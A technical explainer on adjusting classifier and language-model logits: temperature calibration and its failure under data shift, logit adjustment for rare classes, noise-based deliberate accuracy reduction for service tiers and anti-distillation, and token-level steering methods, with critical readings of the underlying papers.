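The comparisons by Zhao and colleagues need some caution. Their main text describes choosing settings on the held-out data, but an appendix gives the criterion as ECE on the test data. That would make every method with settings to tune look better than it is, and temperature scaling has no such settings. Their temperature scaling results are also erratic. On ImageNet, the ECE was 2.77% with 5,000 held-out images and 6.87% with 25,000, although fitting a single number should not give worse results with more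 data. The comparison with UMNN is more informative. The new method leads by 0.17 points on ImageNet, and the standard deviation over five runs was 0.18 for the new method and 0.11 for UMNN.

The penalty mostly preserves accuracy, but not always. In one test on CIFAR-10, the network's error rate was 4.52% before calibration, 4.69% after it without the penalty and 4.52% with the penalty. In another, using only 500 held-out images, the error rate was 4.88% with 5 reference points, 4.72% with 10 and 4.53% with 100. These rates would all be the same if every map had preserved every top answer, so some maps must have changed predictions. Even an unchanged error rate doesn't prove that a map preserved every answer, because a corrected answer can offset a spoiled one. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the top answer before and after the adjustment in safety-critical uses. If the two differ, the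 software could fall back on a single temperature.

### When new data differ from the held-out data

All these methods assume that future inputs resemble the held-out ones. In the first example, a temperature of 2.89 was right for a network with a margin of 4 and an accuracy of 80%. If fog lowers the accuracy to 60% but the margin stays at 4, the confidence is still 0.8. The right temperature would now be 9.87, but the engineer can't find it without labelled photographs taken in fog.

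Experiments on satellite images show the same failure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted a temperature on clear images and then covered the test images with simulated cloud. One model's ECE was 40.0% without the correction and 40.3% with it.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe changes in the data, calibration sometimes left networks less well calibrated than uncorrected ones. This can happen when the network is underconfident on the held-out data. If its margin is 1 and its accuracy is 90%, the fitted temperature is 0.455, which raises the confidence from 0.731 to 0.9. If accuracy on new data then falls to 70%, the original confidence is about 3 points too high and the corrected one is 20 points too high.

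More flexible maps do not solve this problem, since they learn from the same unrepresentative data. *Beyond Overconfidence* found that the difference between temperature-based methods and more elaborate ones shrank as the change in the data grew. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reports that, for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, even methods that learn a separate temperature for each node fail once the data change.

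Adding images unrelated to the task to the held-out set can partly correct for changes in the data. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks and tested them under realistic changes, such as a new scanner or a different way of staining tissue. They added photographs of textures to the held-out set, at about a tenth of its size, and this improved calibration on the changed data for every correction method they tried. A single temperature fitted this way did at least as well as a method designed for changing data. The texture images probably help because they have no right answer and so push the fit towards lower confidence, which would also explain why calibration on unchanged data often got worse. When the researchers averaged the outputs of several networks, the texture images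 no longer helped and often did harm.

### Shifting the logits of rare classes

Calibration doesn't change which answers a classifier chooses, but sometimes those answers need correcting. If 1% of scans show a disease, a classifier that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate but never detects the disease. Researchers who care about rare classes therefore often use the balanced error, which is the unweighted average of the error rates for each class. This classifier has a balanced error of 50%.

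Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, describe a shift that minimises this error. If πᵧ is the frequency of class y in the training data, the rule subtracts its logarithm from the logit:

new logit of y = zᵧ − log πᵧ

The rarer the class, the larger the boost. Versions of the idea are much older, particularly for two-class problems.

To see why the rule is optimal, write the balanced error for L classes as

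1 − (1/L) Σₓ P(x | predicted class of x)

where P(x | y) is the probability of seeing input x among members of class y. Each input contributes one term to the sum, so the best rule gives every input to the class with the largest P(x | y). By Bayes' rule P(x | y) is proportional to P(y | x)/P(y), and taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. If the softmax gives the true probabilities P(y | x), the logit minus log πᵧ is therefore largest for exactly the right class.

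For example, suppose that each of 10,000 scans yields one measurement. The measurement is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with mean 0 for the 9,900 healthy scans and mean 2 for the 100 diseased ones. A perfectly calibrated classifier predicts "diseased" only when the measurement exceeds 3.30. The rule adds 4.605 to the logit for "diseased" and 0.010 to the logit for "healthy", a net shift of 4.595, or log 99. This moves the cut-off to 1, halfway between the two means.

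| Net shift towards "diseased" | Diseased scans found (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Balanced error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 45.2% | 1.0% |
| 2.30 | 44 | 157 | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| 4.60 | 84 | 1,571 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 6.89 | 98 | 5,535 | 28.7% | 55.4% |

The balanced error is lowest at the shift that Menon and colleagues prescribe, but only about one alarm in 20 is correct at that shift. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. When the class makes up 1% of cases, minimising the balanced error means treating one miss as being as bad as 99 false alarms. An operator who thinks a miss is only 10 times as bad should use a shift of log 10, or 2.30 (second row).

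The shift also undoes some of the calibration. A scan at the new cut-off gets an adjusted probability of 0.5 for "diseased", but its real chance of showing the disease is 1%. Someone who needs both good decisions and calibrated probabilities should use the shifted logits to choose the answer and the unshifted ones to report confidence.

### When the class frequency gives the wrong shift

The proof assumes that the probabilities are right, but networks are rarely calibrated by default, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out. Suppose the classifier in the example is overconfident, with logits twice as large as they should be. A shift of 4.60 then has the same effect as a shift of 2.30 on the correct logits, and the classifier finds 44 diseased scans instead of 84. Fitting a temperature before applying the shift would solve this. Alternatively,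 Menon and colleagues multiply the shift by a number τ, which gives the same choices as dividing the logits by a temperature of τ and then applying the full shift.

The class frequencies can overstate the network's bias towards common classes, because training may already have reduced it. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) proposes replacing them with the average probability that the network gives to each class. On 12 networks trained on data with very uneven class sizes, this raised accuracy by 0.22 to 1.67 percentage points.

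Shifting the logits also assumes that members of a class look the same in training and in use, an assumption that *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) examines. It is hardest to meet for the rare classes that the shift is supposed to help, because a few examples may not represent the class well. Adding a constant to a logit cannot correct for features that the network never learned.

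It matters that the correction adds to the logits instead of multiplying them. Some earlier methods divided each logit by the class frequency. If the common class has a logit of 1 and the rare class −0.5, with frequencies of 0.99 and 0.01, division gives 1.01 and −50, which pushes the rare class further behind. The additive correction gives 1.01 and 4.11, so the classifier predicts the rare class.

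### Why recall and false alarms rise together

In the table, both the number of diseased scans found and the number of false alarms increase with every row. This holds for any network and any number of classes. Let b be the shift added to class k, and let g(x) be the amount by which k's original logit trails its best rival on input x, which is negative if k is already ahead. Class k wins when b exceeds g(x), so the inputs it receives are

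S(b) = {x : g(x) < b}

Any input with g(x) below b also has g(x) below every larger shift, so raising b can add inputs to S(b), the set labelled k, but never remove any. Recall for k, the share of its true members that the classifier labels k, therefore cannot fall. Neither can the false-alarm rate, the share of all other inputs labelled k. The added inputs were previously labelled as other classes, so recall for those classes can only stay the same or fall.

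Raising the shift b therefore never lowers recall for class k, but recall alone is a poor test of this control, because a large enough shift labels every input k and brings recall to 100%. The balanced error and the share of alarms that are correct can each rise or fall as b increases. When b rises by a small amount δ, recall grows by the share of k's members whose gap lies between the old and new values of b, so recall jumps if many of them have nearly the same gap.

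### Random shifts towards a chosen class

To favour one class, Wang and colleagues use a one-sided form of logit noise that they call focus modulation. It adds the absolute value of a noise draw ε to the logit of the chosen class only. |ε| follows a folded normal distribution and is never negative, so the noise can't lower that logit.

Their Theorem 3 gives the probability that a class trailing a rival by a gap g stays behind:

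Pr(still behind) = 2Φ(g/σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The class stays behind exactly when |ε| is at most g, which means that ε lies between −g and g, and the formula is the probability of that interval. Only one logit moves, so taking g as the gap to the best rival gives the chance that the final label changes. With a gap of 1, the chosen class overtakes in 32% of draws at σ = 1 and in 68% at σ = 2.4. The chance never falls as σ rises, so this control is monotone too.

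Wang and colleagues tested it on SegFormer-B2, a segmentation model, with the 150 categories of ADE20K. They raised σ in steps of 0.2 and allowed the overall score to fall by up to 0.5%. Pixel accuracy for "Person", the share of true person pixels that the model labels correctly, rose from 91.24% to 96.20% at σ = 2.4. At σ = 1.0, accuracy rose from 75.90% to 83.43% for "Bicycle" and from 42.22% to 53.13% for "Traffic Light". Classes that started close to 100% gained less. For example, "Bus" rose from 92.30% to 93.62%.

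They conclude that focus modulation helps the chosen class without harming the model overall. The evidence that it helps the class is weaker than it looks, because pixel accuracy for a class is its recall, which this method cannot lower. An increase was almost guaranteed, so the experiment measures only how large it was.

The evidence for the second half is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which averages intersection over union (IoU) over all classes. A class's IoU is the number of pixels correctly given its label divided by the number that either belong to the class or receive its label. Unlike pixel accuracy, it counts false alarms. At σ = 1.0, the mIoU fell by only 0.02 points from 46.20%. But with 150 classes, that is a net loss of 3 points summed over the classes. One class could have lost all 3, or several could have lost more in total while the chosen class gained. If the tolerance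 of 0.5% means half a point, it would allow a net loss of 75 points. The 0.02 also seems to be an average over experiments with seven different chosen classes, so the fall for "Bicycle" alone may have been larger or smaller.

The IoU of the chosen class would be a more direct test. For example, if a picture has 1,000 true person pixels and the base model finds 912 of them but wrongly labels 50 other pixels as person, the IoU is 912/1,050, or 86.9%. If focus modulation raises the number found to 962 and the number of false alarms to 150, pixel accuracy rises by 5 points but the IoU falls to 962/1,150, or 83.7%. With 962 pixels found, the IoU improves only if there are at most 107 false alarms. In their results section, Wang and colleagues report neither the IoU of the chosen class nor its false alarms, which matter a great deal for a driver-assistance system that brakes for pedestrians.

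### What the randomness adds

The obvious alternative to focus modulation is a constant shift equal to the average of |ε|, which is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. At σ = 2.4, the shift is 1.91, and it relabels exactly the pixels where "Person" trails by less than that. With noise, "Person" stays behind in 32% of draws when it trails by 1, and moves ahead in 21% when it trails by 3. The noise therefore misses some pixels that are likely to be people according to the model and relabels others that are unlikely to be.

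Adding |ε| is the same as choosing a constant shift at random for each pixel, so the noisy method's recall and false-alarm rate are averages of the rates at different constant shifts. As a constant shift grows, it normally accepts the most promising pixels first, so each further gain in recall brings more false alarms than the last. Averaging over several shifts therefore gives lower recall than the single constant shift with the same false-alarm rate. Noise could do better only if pixels where the person score trails by a lot were more likely to show people than pixels where it trails by a little.

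In the scan example, the loss is substantial. With a constant shift of 4.60, the classifier finds 84 of the 100 diseased scans and raises 1,571 false alarms. With folded noise of the same average, it finds about 66 and raises roughly 2,800. The shifts in the segmentation experiments were smaller, so the loss there may be smaller too, but Wang and colleagues report no comparison with a constant shift.

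Noise makes the response on a single input gradual, since the chance of a new label rises smoothly with σ, whereas a constant shift changes the label all at once. This difference matters little over a whole dataset, because the gaps between logits vary across inputs and a growing constant shift changes their labels one after another. With noise, however, the same photograph can get different labels on different runs. If the software draws separate noise for each pixel, neighbouring pixels with identical logits can also get different labels, which leaves the outline of a pedestrian speckled.

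## Can a model's quality be turned down by a chosen amount?

Adding random noise to a model's logits suits an owner who wants the model to make more mistakes, though noise is a poor way to favour one class. Rescaling the logits leaves the top answer unchanged, so it adds no mistakes, and shifting them pushes the extra mistakes towards particular classes. Wang and colleagues therefore add noise to every logit, a method they call utility modulation.

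### Why an owner would lower quality

A developer might turn down a model's quality to sell the tiers described earlier, or to limit copying by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can do it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three rival laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

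A provider can close an account that it suspects of copying its model, but heavy legitimate use can look much the same. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the account open and adding noise to its answers. A customer flagged by mistake then loses some accuracy instead of all access, so the provider can flag accounts more readily. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Adding noise would instead make each harvested answer less useful.

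Too little noise leaves the copy almost as good as before, and too much makes the answers visibly wrong. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warn in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that large-scale copiers already check the quality of answers to detect countermeasures.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, without telling the users who made those requests. Its methods included changing the prompt, activation steering and fine-tuning a small number of weights, but not logit noise. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and added that the company withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. Anthropic's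 *System Card* (2026), revised two days after the launch, describes a visible replacement in which Anthropic's apps pass such requests to a weaker model and tell the user. Early prototypes of the hidden version had caused repeated reasoning failures.

### What noise does to accuracy

Wang and colleagues applied normally distributed noise to networks that others had trained, raising its standard deviation σ in steps of 0.2. They tested ResNet-56 on image classification, SegFormer-B2 on segmentation, and Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on two sets of questions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems that the model answers in writing, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions with four options on 57 subjects.

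| Task | No noise | Intermediate noise | Strongest noise | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94.37% | 72.08% (σ = 5) | 20.00% (σ = 20) | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 72.62% | 43.62% (σ = 5) | 4.59% (σ = 20) | 1% |
| ADE20K, mIoU | 46.20% | 31.42% (σ = 3) | 1.24% | – |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 80.74% | 59.36% (σ = 1.6) | 2.12% | near 0 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 66.40% | – | 28.03% | 25% |

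Wang and colleagues describe three stages as the noise increases. Accuracy hardly changes at first, because the top logit is well above the others. It drops quickly once the noise is about as large as the typical gap between logits, then levels off near random guessing. The useful range of σ depends on the network. Llama's logits vary less than those of the image classifiers, so the researchers had to stop at a lower σ for Llama.

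They also claim that Llama's text stays grammatical and coherent under noise and only becomes wordier. They support this with four sample outputs at σ = 2.2 and do not measure fluency. In one sample, the model has to work out how much of $50 a girl has left. It writes both that she had more than $40 and that she has more than $45 left, before arriving at the correct $15. In another, it correctly gives the total of three flocks of sheep as 260 but writes the calculation as 20 × 80 × 160, which is 256,000. In a third, it takes "two times older" to mean two years older and gives the wrong answer. The sentences are readable, but the reasoning in the first sample is hardly coherent, and four samples cannot show how often the text breaks down.

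For a classifier, there is a simpler way to get a predictable drop. The owner could replace a random share q of the answers with random guesses. If the base accuracy is A₀ and there are K classes, the new accuracy is on average

(1 − q)A₀ + q/K

which falls in a straight line as q rises. Replacing 26.4% of the answers would bring the CIFAR-10 network to 72.08%, with no need to find the right σ by experiment. Wang and colleagues do not compare their method with this one.

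Noise has the advantage of producing more plausible mistakes than random guessing. For the photograph with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit, noise with σ = 1 changes the answer to "dog" in 22% of draws and to "rabbit" in 5%. A random guess would choose "dog" and "rabbit" equally often. The difference matters even more for a language model, because a token chosen at random from the whole vocabulary would usually ruin the sentence.

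### The flaw in the ranking formula

To show that owners can control the drop precisely, Wang and colleagues calculate the chance that noise leaves the logits in their original order. Suppose there are n logits, sorted from lowest to highest, and let Δᵢ be the gap between the i-th and the next. Their Theorem 1 states that

Pr(order kept) = Φ(Δ₁/(√2σ)) × Φ(Δ₂/(√2σ)) × … × Φ(Δₙ₋₁/(√2σ))

with Φ as before the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. Each factor is correct. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of √2σ, so two logits with a gap of Δ keep their order with probability Φ(Δ/(√2σ)).

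The proof is wrong to multiply the factors. It treats the comparisons as independent because the draws are, but neighbouring comparisons share a draw. If the middle one of three logits gets a high draw, it is more likely to stay above the lowest but also more likely to overtake the highest.

With three equal logits, each factor is Φ(0), or 1/2, so the formula gives 1/4. But independent noise is equally likely to put the logits in any of six orders, so the true probability is 1/6. With ten equal logits, the formula gives 1/512, while the true probability is 1/3,628,800.

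The formula in Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on the true probability, which can be far too high. Neighbouring differences are negatively correlated, and Slepian's inequality, a standard result about normal variables, implies that the true probability is then at most the product. *Caliber*, a later paper that shares two authors with the original, describes the formula as an approximation.

Correcting the formula would not be enough, because it describes the whole ranking, and accuracy depends only on the top answer. In the cat example with σ = 1, the whole ranking stays the same in 53.6% of draws (the formula gives 57.8%), but "cat" stays on top in 72.9%. With 100 classes the difference can be very large, since noise can reorder the other 99 classes without changing the predicted label.

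Wang and colleagues also place the sharpest fall where σ² is close to the average gap between logits, which cannot be right in general. Doubling every logit doubles the gaps, and σ must then double to have the same effect, which quadruples σ². The gaps should therefore be compared with σ rather than σ².

### The chance that the top answer survives

*Caliber* replaces the ranking formula with an exact one for the label. Let a be the top output and gⱼ its lead over rival j, and write the noise on each logit as σ times a standard normal draw ξ. The top answer survives if no rival overtakes it:

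ξⱼ − ξₐ < gⱼ/σ for every rival j

All these comparisons share the draw ξₐ, so their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied either. But if ξₐ is fixed at some value u, each comparison depends only on its rival's own draw. The comparisons are then independent, rival j stays behind with probability Φ(gⱼ/σ + u), and multiplying is correct. Averaging over all values of u gives

π(σ) = ∫ φ(u) · Πⱼ Φ(gⱼ/σ + u) du

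where φ is the standard normal density and π(σ) is the probability that the label survives.

Proving that this probability falls as σ rises does not require the integral, only that the top answer is not tied with another. Every lead gⱼ is then positive, so raising σ lowers every limit gⱼ/σ. Any set of draws that leaves the top answer in place at σ = 2 therefore also does so at σ = 1, but some sets that leave it in place at σ = 1 change it at σ = 2. The probability falls strictly from 1, with no noise, towards 1/K, the chance level for K classes.

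With two classes, the integral reduces to Φ(g/(√2σ)). For a gap of g = 2, the label stays the same with probability 0.92 at σ = 1, 0.76 at σ = 2 and 0.64 at σ = 4. The probability approaches 0.5 as σ grows.

Averaged over many inputs, π(σ) is the expected agreement with the base model, or the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same. Agreement falls strictly as σ rises, so each target between 1/K and 1 corresponds to exactly one σ. An owner can find it by running the model once on a set of inputs, which need no labels, saving the logits and solving for σ numerically. *Caliber* reports results for this method on 17 image classifiers and eight language models, with agreement targets from 0.6 to 0.9. The average error was 0.08% of the target and the largest was 0.27%.

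Agreement therefore satisfies the monotone condition. The smooth condition also requires a limit on how fast agreement falls. For one input with two classes and a gap of g, the survival probability falls fastest at σ = g/2, at a rate of 0.415/g per unit of σ. With a gap of 2, raising σ by 0.2 therefore lowers the survival probability by at most about 4 percentage points. But this maximum rate grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so no single constant bounds it for every input.

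Agreement falls more gradually over a whole dataset than for a single input, because different inputs reach their steepest point at different values of σ. If the density of margins never exceeds ρ per unit, averaging the two-class rate over the margins shows that agreement falls by at most ρ/√π, or about 0.564ρ, per unit of σ. With ρ = 0.2, for example, a step of 0.2 in σ lowers agreement by at most 2.3 percentage points. How smoothly agreement falls therefore depends on the network and its inputs as much as on the noise. If many inputs had nearly the same small margin, ρ would be much higher and agreement could fall abruptly.

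### Why accuracy need not fall steadily

Customers care more about accuracy than about agreement with the base model. When the base model is wrong, noise can move the correct answer to the top, so adding noise can improve accuracy.

Suppose a two-class network is right on 90 of 100 photographs, each by a margin of 6, and wrong on the other 10, each by a margin of 1. Mild noise changes almost none of the right answers but corrects some of the wrong ones.

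| σ | Agreement with base model | Accuracy | Part of accuracy from originally correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 97.6% | 92.4% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 94.9% | 92.1% | 88.5% |
| 4 | 82.7% | 81.3% | 77.0% |

An owner who chose σ = 1 for the free tier would give free users slightly better answers than paying customers get. As in this example, real networks usually have smaller margins on inputs they get wrong, but many of their correct answers also have small margins.

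The *Caliber* researchers prove that accuracy must stay within a corridor. Let A₀ be the base accuracy and π̄(σ) the average survival probability over the inputs that the base model gets right. For an input that it gets wrong, let h be the lead of the wrong answer over the correct one. Accuracy A(σ) then satisfies

A₀ · π̄(σ) ≤ A(σ) ≤ A₀ · π̄(σ) + (1 − A₀) · β(σ)

where β(σ) is the average of Φ(−h/(√2σ)) over the wrong inputs.

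The floor counts only the correct answers that survive, as in the last column of the table, and it falls strictly as σ increases. The ceiling adds the largest possible contribution from corrected mistakes. A mistake is corrected only if the right answer overtakes the wrong one, which happens with probability Φ(−h/(√2σ)) and therefore less than half the time. With two classes, as in the example, overtaking is enough, so accuracy equals the ceiling. With more classes, the right answer must also beat every other class, so accuracy is usually below the ceiling.

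The corridor's width is (1 − A₀)β(σ), so weaker models have wider corridors. At a setting that keeps 85% of the base accuracy, the width is 2 to 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 6 to 8 on CIFAR-100 and 6 to 14 on MMLU. Accuracy stayed within the corridor in all the experiments.

These widths limit how close an owner can set two tiers and still guarantee their order. The weaker tier is certain to be worse only if its ceiling is below the stronger tier's floor. On MMLU, that could mean separating the two floors by as much as 14 points. Closer tiers may well be in the right order, but the owner has to measure them to check.

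The corridor also applies only to accuracy. In segmentation, mIoU can fall much faster because it also counts false alarms. Suppose a picture has 10,000 background pixels and 100 bird pixels. If noise relabels 1% of the background pixels as "bird" and changes nothing else, 99% of all pixels are still correct, but the IoU for "bird" drops from 100% to 50%.

*A Slice or the Whole Pie?* (Tao, 2025), a student thesis from the same research group, reports a sudden drop of this kind. On a network that segments photographs into common objects, mIoU fell from 73.7% at σ = 0.8 to 36.3% at σ = 1. The thesis is inconsistent about the σ at which the drop occurs, so the figures are not very reliable, but they suggest that some networks may not decline as gradually as SegFormer-B2.

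### Setting the noise for a target

An owner normally has a target accuracy, such as 60%, and needs to find the σ that produces it. That σ varies widely between networks. On ImageNet, σ = 2.47 lowers ViT-B/16 to about 50% accuracy, while ResNet-50 still has 70% accuracy at σ = 2.89.

*Caliber* deals with this by measuring noise relative to each model's own margins. The owner runs the model without noise on labelled validation examples, finds the median margin S, and defines the noise intensity as

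v = σ²/S²

At v = 1, the noise's standard deviation equals the median margin. Scaling the noise by the median margin exactly removes the effect of a network's overall logit scale, because the survival formula depends only on the ratio of each lead to σ.

The next step puts accuracy on a common scale that runs from 1 at the base accuracy A₀ to 0 at random guessing:

Ã = (A − 1/K)/(A₀ − 1/K)

The owner adds simulated noise of various strengths to the saved logits, records the accuracy each time, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

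Ã(v) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + (v/v₅₀)ᵖ)

Here v₅₀ is the intensity at which accuracy has fallen halfway to its lowest level, p controls how steep the fall is, and c is that lowest level, which is usually close to zero. The curve is flat at first, then steep, then flat again, like the three stages in the earlier experiments. It always falls as v rises, so the owner can invert it to find the intensity for a target Ã:

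v = v₅₀ · ((1 − Ã)/(Ã − c))^(1/p)

and then σ = S√v.

Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-choice test and its owner wants to lower that to 55%. The target on the common scale is (0.55 − 0.25)/(0.70 − 0.25), or 0.667. If the median margin is 2 and the fit gives v₅₀ = 1.5, p = 1.2 and c = 0, then v = 0.84 and σ = 1.84.

*Caliber* tested this procedure on 25 combinations of image classifier and dataset. Measured accuracy differed from the target by 1.1% of the target on average and 5.0% in the worst case. For a target of 50%, an error of 1.1% is about half a percentage point. The table gives the results for five of the eight ImageNet networks, showing the σ the procedure chose followed by the measured accuracy.

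| Network | Base accuracy | Target 70% | Target 50% | Target 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | σ = 2.89: 70.0% | σ = 4.32: 50.1% | σ = 6.89: 19.9% |
| VGG-16 | 72.2% | σ = 0.80: 69.7% | σ = 2.98: 49.9% | σ = 6.94: 20.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 78.3% | σ = 1.49: 69.0% | σ = 2.35: 51.0% | σ = 3.78: 19.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 84.5% | σ = 1.90: 71.0% | σ = 2.53: 49.9% | σ = 3.67: 20.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.7% | σ = 1.88: 71.2% | σ = 2.47: 49.9% | σ = 3.58: 20.0% |

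The networks also differ in how steeply accuracy falls as σ rises. Between the first and last targets, raising σ by 0.2 lowers accuracy by an average of about 1.6 percentage points for VGG-16 and about 5.8 for ConvNeXt-T. An owner who raises σ by hand in equal steps would therefore get very uneven accuracy tiers, which is a good reason to specify the accuracy and calculate σ from it.

For eight language models answering MMLU questions, the average error was 1.4% of the target and the largest was 3.4%. A model that answers questions about images had an average error of 0.6%. The errors were positive for all nine models at the target of 90% of base accuracy and negative for seven of the nine at 60%, so the true curve is not quite logistic. The deviation matters little in practice, because testing on about 2,000 examples already makes a measured accuracy uncertain by about one percentage point.

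An owner with many models may prefer to fit one curve for a task and reuse it, so that each new model needs only its median margin and base accuracy. *Caliber* tested this by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the curve to the others and applying it to the one left out. The average error was 3.7% on CIFAR-10, 8.8% on CIFAR-100 and 8.2% on MMLU. Errors for individual models ranged from about 3% for Mistral and Phi to 11–13% for the Qwen models.

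Shared curves are less accurate because the median margin captures only one feature of the logits. Suppose one classifier has a single alternative 2 points behind the top answer, and another has nine, all 2 points behind. Both have a margin of 2, so σ = 2 gives v = 1 for both. But the top answer stays highest with probability 0.76 in the first and 0.34 in the second, because any of the nine alternatives can end up scoring higher. On the common scale, which allows for random guessing, the difference narrows to 0.52 versus 0.27.

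The median margin may not be the best choice. When the researchers fitted shared curves to all the models at once, using the mean margin instead reduced the average error from 8.0% to 5.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 7.2% to 4.3% on MMLU. They chose the median because a few ambiguous examples cannot distort it, but this made no measurable difference with 2,000 examples.

### Who loses the most accuracy

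When noise lowers a model to 75% of its base accuracy, the loss varies across kinds of input. Noise is most likely to change answers on inputs with small margins, where the decision was already close. At this setting, it changed 39.1% of all answers on MMLU, but 59.8% among the 20% of questions with the smallest margins. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 42.6% and 72.8%.

The overall rates are well above 25% because many changes do not reduce accuracy. Some replace one wrong answer with another, and a few correct a mistake. A customer who compared their answers with a paying user's would therefore notice more differences than the drop in accuracy suggests.

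Because the noise changes hard answers more often than easy ones, the quality a customer gets depends on the inputs they send. Someone who sends only easy questions may notice almost nothing, while someone with unusual or difficult ones may get much less than 75% of the base accuracy. Replacing a random share of answers with guesses would change easy and hard answers equally often. The calculated σ is right only for customers whose inputs resemble the validation examples. If a clinic's scans are blurrier than those used to set σ, their margins will probably be smaller, and the noise will then reduce accuracy more than intended. *Caliber* advises against using the method in safety-critical systems.

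The method is designed for services that return a score for each possible answer. In the paper's tests, models trained on the noisy scores were also less accurate, although a copier could recover much of the loss by repeating queries and averaging the results. If a service returns only the label, the owner can degrade a copier's data only by changing labels, which also gives legitimate users on the same account more wrong answers.

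The language-model results come from the same kind of service, one that makes a single decision among a few options. For each MMLU question, the researchers added noise once to the logits of the candidate answer letters and picked the highest, so the survival formula applies directly. When a model writes its answer, the software adds new noise at every token, and each changed token affects everything that follows. *Caliber* leaves this case to future work and notes that the errors may compound. In the GSM8K experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model did write its answers, and accuracy declined gradually as σ rose. But the experiment covers one model on short problems with a single correct number. For essays or code, an owner would need a way to measure quality before choosing how much to remove.

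## Can a language model be steered one token at a time?

Logit noise makes text worse without pushing it in any particular direction. An operator who wants simpler, politer or more carefully reasoned text needs a shift that favours some tokens over others, and has to get the numbers from somewhere. The operator can write them by hand, count words in labelled text, or compare the outputs of two models. (A value function can also supply them, mainly where the aim is to exclude unwanted outputs.)

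### One bias for every step

The simplest shift is a fixed list:

z′(v) = z(v) + b(v)

where z(v) is the logit of token v and b(v) is the operator's bias for it, which is zero for every token not on the list. OpenAI's logit_bias setting works this way. It needs no second model and almost no extra computation. A bias of b multiplies a token's odds by exp(b), so the effect depends on the token's starting probability. A bias of 1 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.01 only to 0.027.

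The bias applies at every step, whether or not the token fits there. Suppose an operator wants politer text from a model that gives "please" a probability of 0.001 at each step, or about one "please" per 1,000 tokens. A bias of 5 raises the probability to 0.129, or about 129 per 1,000 tokens. A bias small enough to avoid this overuse may have little effect where "please" belongs.

The list also has to cover every form of a word. "Thanks" at the start of a text and "thanks" after a space are separate tokens in the vocabulary of Llama, Meta's family of language models. A rare word usually consists of several tokens, which also occur in other words.

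### Counting words in labelled text

An and colleagues build the list automatically. Their method, SWAI, starts from labeled texts, such as news articles rewritten for elementary, intermediate and advanced readers. It compares how often each token appears in texts at the target level with how often it appears in texts at the other levels combined.

Let c be the token's count in the target texts and N the total number of tokens there, and let c′ and N′ be the same quantities for the other texts. The score is a difference between two log-odds:

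s = log[(c + a)/(N + A − c − a)] − log[(c′ + a)/(N′ + A − c′ − a)]

Here a is 1% of the token's count across all the texts, with a minimum of 0.01, and A is the sum of a over all tokens. This smoothing keeps the logarithms finite when a token is missing from one group of texts, and it pulls every score slightly towards zero.

A few chance occurrences can still give a rare token a high score, so SWAI divides the score by an estimate of its standard error:

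t = s / √(1/(c + a) + 1/(c′ + a))

For example, suppose the elementary texts contain 100,000 tokens, the other texts contain 300,000, and A is 4,000. If "people" appears 600 times in the elementary texts and 900 times in the others, s is 0.68 and t is 13.0. A word that appears three times in the elementary texts and once in the others has a much higher s, 2.15, but its t is only 1.9. In the actual table, "people" has the highest score for elementary texts, 13.74.

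At each step, SWAI takes the 100 tokens with the highest logits, ranks them by t, and adds a constant δ, normally 1.5, to the logits of the top 50:

z′(v) = z(v) + δ if v is one of the 50 favoured tokens, and z(v) otherwise

Restricting the choice to the 100 most likely tokens avoids boosting words that make no sense in the sentence. But the rule is still crude, because it gives a token with a score of 13 the same boost as one with a score of 0.2, and it always boosts 50 tokens, even if fewer suit the target. The table was also missing 14% to 19% of the favoured tokens in the reading-level tests and 28% to 36% in the politeness tests, so there was no evidence for or against them.

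SWAI is an exponential tilt in which favoured tokens score 1 and all others score 0. With δ = 1.5, it multiplies the combined odds of the favoured tokens by 4.48. If their combined probability was 0.4, it becomes 0.75. Looking up scores in a table takes negligible time, but a model with a different vocabulary needs a new table.

### Subtracting one model from another

A table gives a token the same score in every sentence, whereas a second model can take the sentence into account. DExperts, a method from 2021, fine-tunes two small models, an "expert" on text with the desired quality and an "anti-expert" on text with the opposite quality. At each step it computes

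z′ = z + α(z_expert − z_anti-expert)

where α is the control strength. A token gains if the expert gives it a higher logit than the anti-expert does. To protect fluency, the method considers only tokens that pass the base model's own filter, such as top_p.

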